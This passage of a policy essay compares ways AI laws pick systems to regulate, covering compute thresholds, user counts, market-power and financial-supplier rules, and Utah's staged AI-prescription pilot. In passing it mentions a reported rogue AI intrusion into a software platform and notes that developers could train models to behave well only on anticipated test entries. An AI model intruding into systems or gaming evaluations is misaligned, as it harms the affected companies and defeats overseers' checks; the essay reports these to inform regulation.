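Developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the rules for general-purpose models are in force, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan,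 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The threshold isn't the whole test. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. For designation, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

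- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on capability tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end users.

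The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technology makes this necessary.

Annex XIII covers several things that a profile would record. A model's tools belong in the means field, and its numbers of users show how many targets it could reach. But none of the criteria shows what the model can get anyone to do. A model used by ten thousand businesses might have little power over them if they could replace it in an afternoon. The annex also gives no weights for the criteria, so the Commission has to decide how much a model's autonomy matters relative to its number of users.

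### What training compute misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a Twitter clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

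These models could still fall under the EU's rules, because the EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The 10²⁶ line matters more in California, where the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall outside that definition. Anthropic would still have some duties as a company if it had trained even one model above the line, but SB 53's duties for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the rest.

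As training methods improve, more models will fall below any fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell to a quarter each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year and about 6 × 10²⁴ the year after. It would then be below the EU threshold too, though its power over voters or hospitals would not have changed.

Even at a single date, training compute is a weak guide to an AI system's power over a particular target. In the large UK persuasion study, two versions of GPT-4o differed more in persuasiveness than the gain from ten times more training compute. Compute also doesn't reflect a system's permissions, such as whether an AI financial adviser can execute trades.

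A law can cover the right company and still miss an important event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI intrusion. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform causes neither. A description of power by target and issue would have covered the intrusion if it listed other companies' servers as an issue.

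California may revise its approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in carrying out SB 53. That law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. In November 2026, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

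Replacing compute with another number creates new problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can change the figure through their choice of training and test formats, and a limit might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

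In the report's example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), so it predicted text better, but it scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities (137 against 149). A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

### Counting users

Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health and fundamental rights.

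The number of users counts a system's possible targets. It suits persuasion better than compute does, because the total effect depends on how many people the system reaches. But it leaves out the effect on each person. A service that persuaded 1% of its 45 million users would change 450,000 minds, while one that persuaded 15% of its 4 million users would change 600,000 and still fall far below the threshold of 45 million users.

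The Act already applies to some AI products. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X, a designated platform, had assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok. ChatGPT is a harder case because the Act covers search engines and platforms, and ChatGPT is only partly a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. As of January 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

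Simple numbers can also lead to lawsuits. The online shop Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its 83 million users should count, because hosting outside sellers was the part of its business that made it a platform, and the other users hadn't seen those sellers' products. In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled against Zalando, which could not tell the two groups apart.

### Who can switch?

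Two other laws test how easily customers could manage without a company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company *strategic market status* for a specific digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, and its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA can then set rules for the company's conduct in that activity.

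The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Google could therefore face rules about one AI product and none about another, even if both run on the same model.

Such rules can be specific. For example, in January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries. The target is a publisher, and the issue is whether Google may use its articles in this way. A publisher that refuses loses visitors if refusing also makes it less prominent in search. The proposed rule would reduce that loss without limiting how capable Google's models can be.

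DORA comes closest to Emerson's idea of dependence. It requires the EU's financial supervisors to identify technology suppliers that are critical to banks, insurers and other financial firms. They consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, how much those firms need it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Indirect reliance counts, so an AI developer could be critical even if banks used its models only through a cloud company.

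The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers. It included Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, but no company that mainly develops AI models. That seems reasonable if banks could replace their chatbots more easily than the computers that hold their accounts. That could change as banks hand more work to AI agents.

DORA's supervisors also look at the whole financial sector, so they can see that many banks share a supplier even if each bank thinks its own dependence is manageable. Separate profiles of the banks would miss this. But the criteria would not reveal that five separate suppliers had trained similar models that would reject the same borrowers.

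The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses come close to Dahl's measure. From December 2027, they will cover systems used in tasks such as choosing job applicants and judging whether people can repay loans. A system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A bank that claims this exemption is in effect claiming that M is close to zero. The best test would be to have loan officers decide on similar applications with and without the system.

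### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments to people who had not visited a doctor. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), only adults in Utah can use the service, which prescribes only creams and gels and doesn't treat severe acne. The system must choose treatments from a pre-approved list. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

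The state gives the system more freedom in stages:

| Stage | Who issues the prescription | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 patients | The AI, once a doctor approves | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| The next 500 patients | The AI alone | Daily, after the AI has prescribed |
| Later patients | The AI alone | A weekly sample |

The system's authority covers the same issue at every stage, but its power changes. In the first stage, it can affect treatment only by influencing a doctor. From the second stage on, it can prescribe without going through a doctor, though the patient can still ignore the prescription.

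Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is good evidence that the recommendations were reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the system influenced the clinicians, because some may have approved a treatment they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Utah could measure that influence in the first stage by asking doctors, for half the patients, to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's.

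Suppose doctors would disagree with 4% of the AI's prescriptions. In the first stage, they could change about four before anyone used them. In the second, they would notice about 20 among the next 500 patients, but only after the AI had issued them. In the third, if doctors checked 20 of the 200 prescriptions issued in a week, they would disagree with eight of the 200, but there would be about a 42% chance that none of those eight were among the 20 they checked.

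This may be acceptable for acne cream, because most mistakes would be minor and a patient can stop using it, but it would not be for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Utah can learn little from success with creams about whether to add the pill, so a new drug should start again at the first stage.

The number of patients treated is also not enough to justify loosening the review. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they had found none after 600 cases, at the end of the second stage, it could still be about 0.5%. The state should decide in advance what error rate it will accept and which findings would send the system back a stage.

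Utah's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. Both governments may therefore need to approve the same entry in the system's profile.

### The case for a simple threshold

Training compute has advantages over a profile as a legal test. A developer can calculate whether a model will exceed the threshold before spending any money, and a regulator can check the calculation against records of chips and electricity. A profile requires experiments on people, which take months and may lead to disputes about the baseline.

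Regulators also have few staff for this work. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it wanted profiles of 50 models with 20 entries each, each person would be responsible for about 28 entries. Developers or outside evaluators could run the experiments, but the unit's staff would still have to check them.

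Uncertainty in test results would create a legal problem. Suppose a law banned chatbots that shift voting intentions by more than 5 points. A chatbot with a true effect of 4 points, tested with a standard error of 1 point, would fail about 16% of the time, so its developer could break the law through bad luck. Broad criteria can also be unpredictable, as when two courts reached different results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic under separate laws.

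This is a good reason not to define an offense by an estimated M. A law could instead require certain tests, punish developers who skip or falsify them, and use the results to choose safeguards. A developer would then know what it had to do even if it couldn't predict the test results. Under Utah's pilot, Nolla similarly knows in advance how much review each stage involves.

Developers can game both compute thresholds and rules based on profiles. A developer can stay under a compute threshold by stopping training just below it, then improve the model in ways that need less computation. If the rule uses a profile, the developer can choose a flattering baseline, test a weak version of the product, or train the model to behave well on the entries it expects. Regulators can make this harder by setting the baseline themselves, testing the product that customers actually use, and keeping some entries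 secret until the test. If a developer passes by making its model less able to manipulate voters, the rule has worked for voters, but the regulator still needs to check other targets.

A more serious objection concerns disclosure. If a public profile reported that an AI agent can get into a certain hospital's records, criminals would learn where to attack, but if nothing were published, other hospitals would not know that they might have the same weakness.

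DORA offers a partial solution. Financial firms give supervisors confidential registers of their technology contracts, while the public sees only the list of critical suppliers. An AI regulator could tell the affected hospital first, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish the result for hospitals in general. Anthropic took a similar approach with HAWK's designers. But some weaknesses, such as a group of voters being unusually easy to mislead, cannot be fixed quickly. The regulator should keep those details private for longer and publish the safeguards it requires.

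### A number first, then a profile

A law can use an easily measured threshold to determine which developers must be assessed, and a short profile to determine what they must do. The AI Act already works partly like this. Developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations can follow a code of practice under which they assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list divides the problem by issue, much as developers' own safety frameworks do. A regulator could add targets where they matter, such as voters for manipulation and hospitals for cyberattacks.

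The measure that triggers regulation should suit the issue. For political persuasion, the number of users would work better than training compute. For dependence, the trigger could be the share of banks or hospitals that use a supplier for essential work. Compute remains useful for dangers that depend mainly on the system's ability, such as help with weapons. It is also one of the few numbers available before a model exists.

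A low threshold covers more dangerous systems but also more harmless ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a draft US bill, written by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He says the threshold is about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were less than ten times above 10²⁵. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would exclude them all.

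Sacks's concern about small companies is reasonable if crossing the threshold immediately brings heavy duties. The concern is weaker if a company that crosses it only has to answer a few questions about who uses the model, for what, and with which permissions. A company whose model summarizes recipes could stop after answering these questions, but one whose agents can log in to hospital systems would also have to test whether staff notice an unauthorized login, even if both companies used the same amount of computation.

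Some systems will still fall below every trigger. Reports from the people affected and the AI Act's power to designate individual models are useful in these cases. If several hospitals reported that a little-known system was changing their doctors' decisions, a regulator could ask for that one entry in the system's profile without proving that the system was powerful in general.
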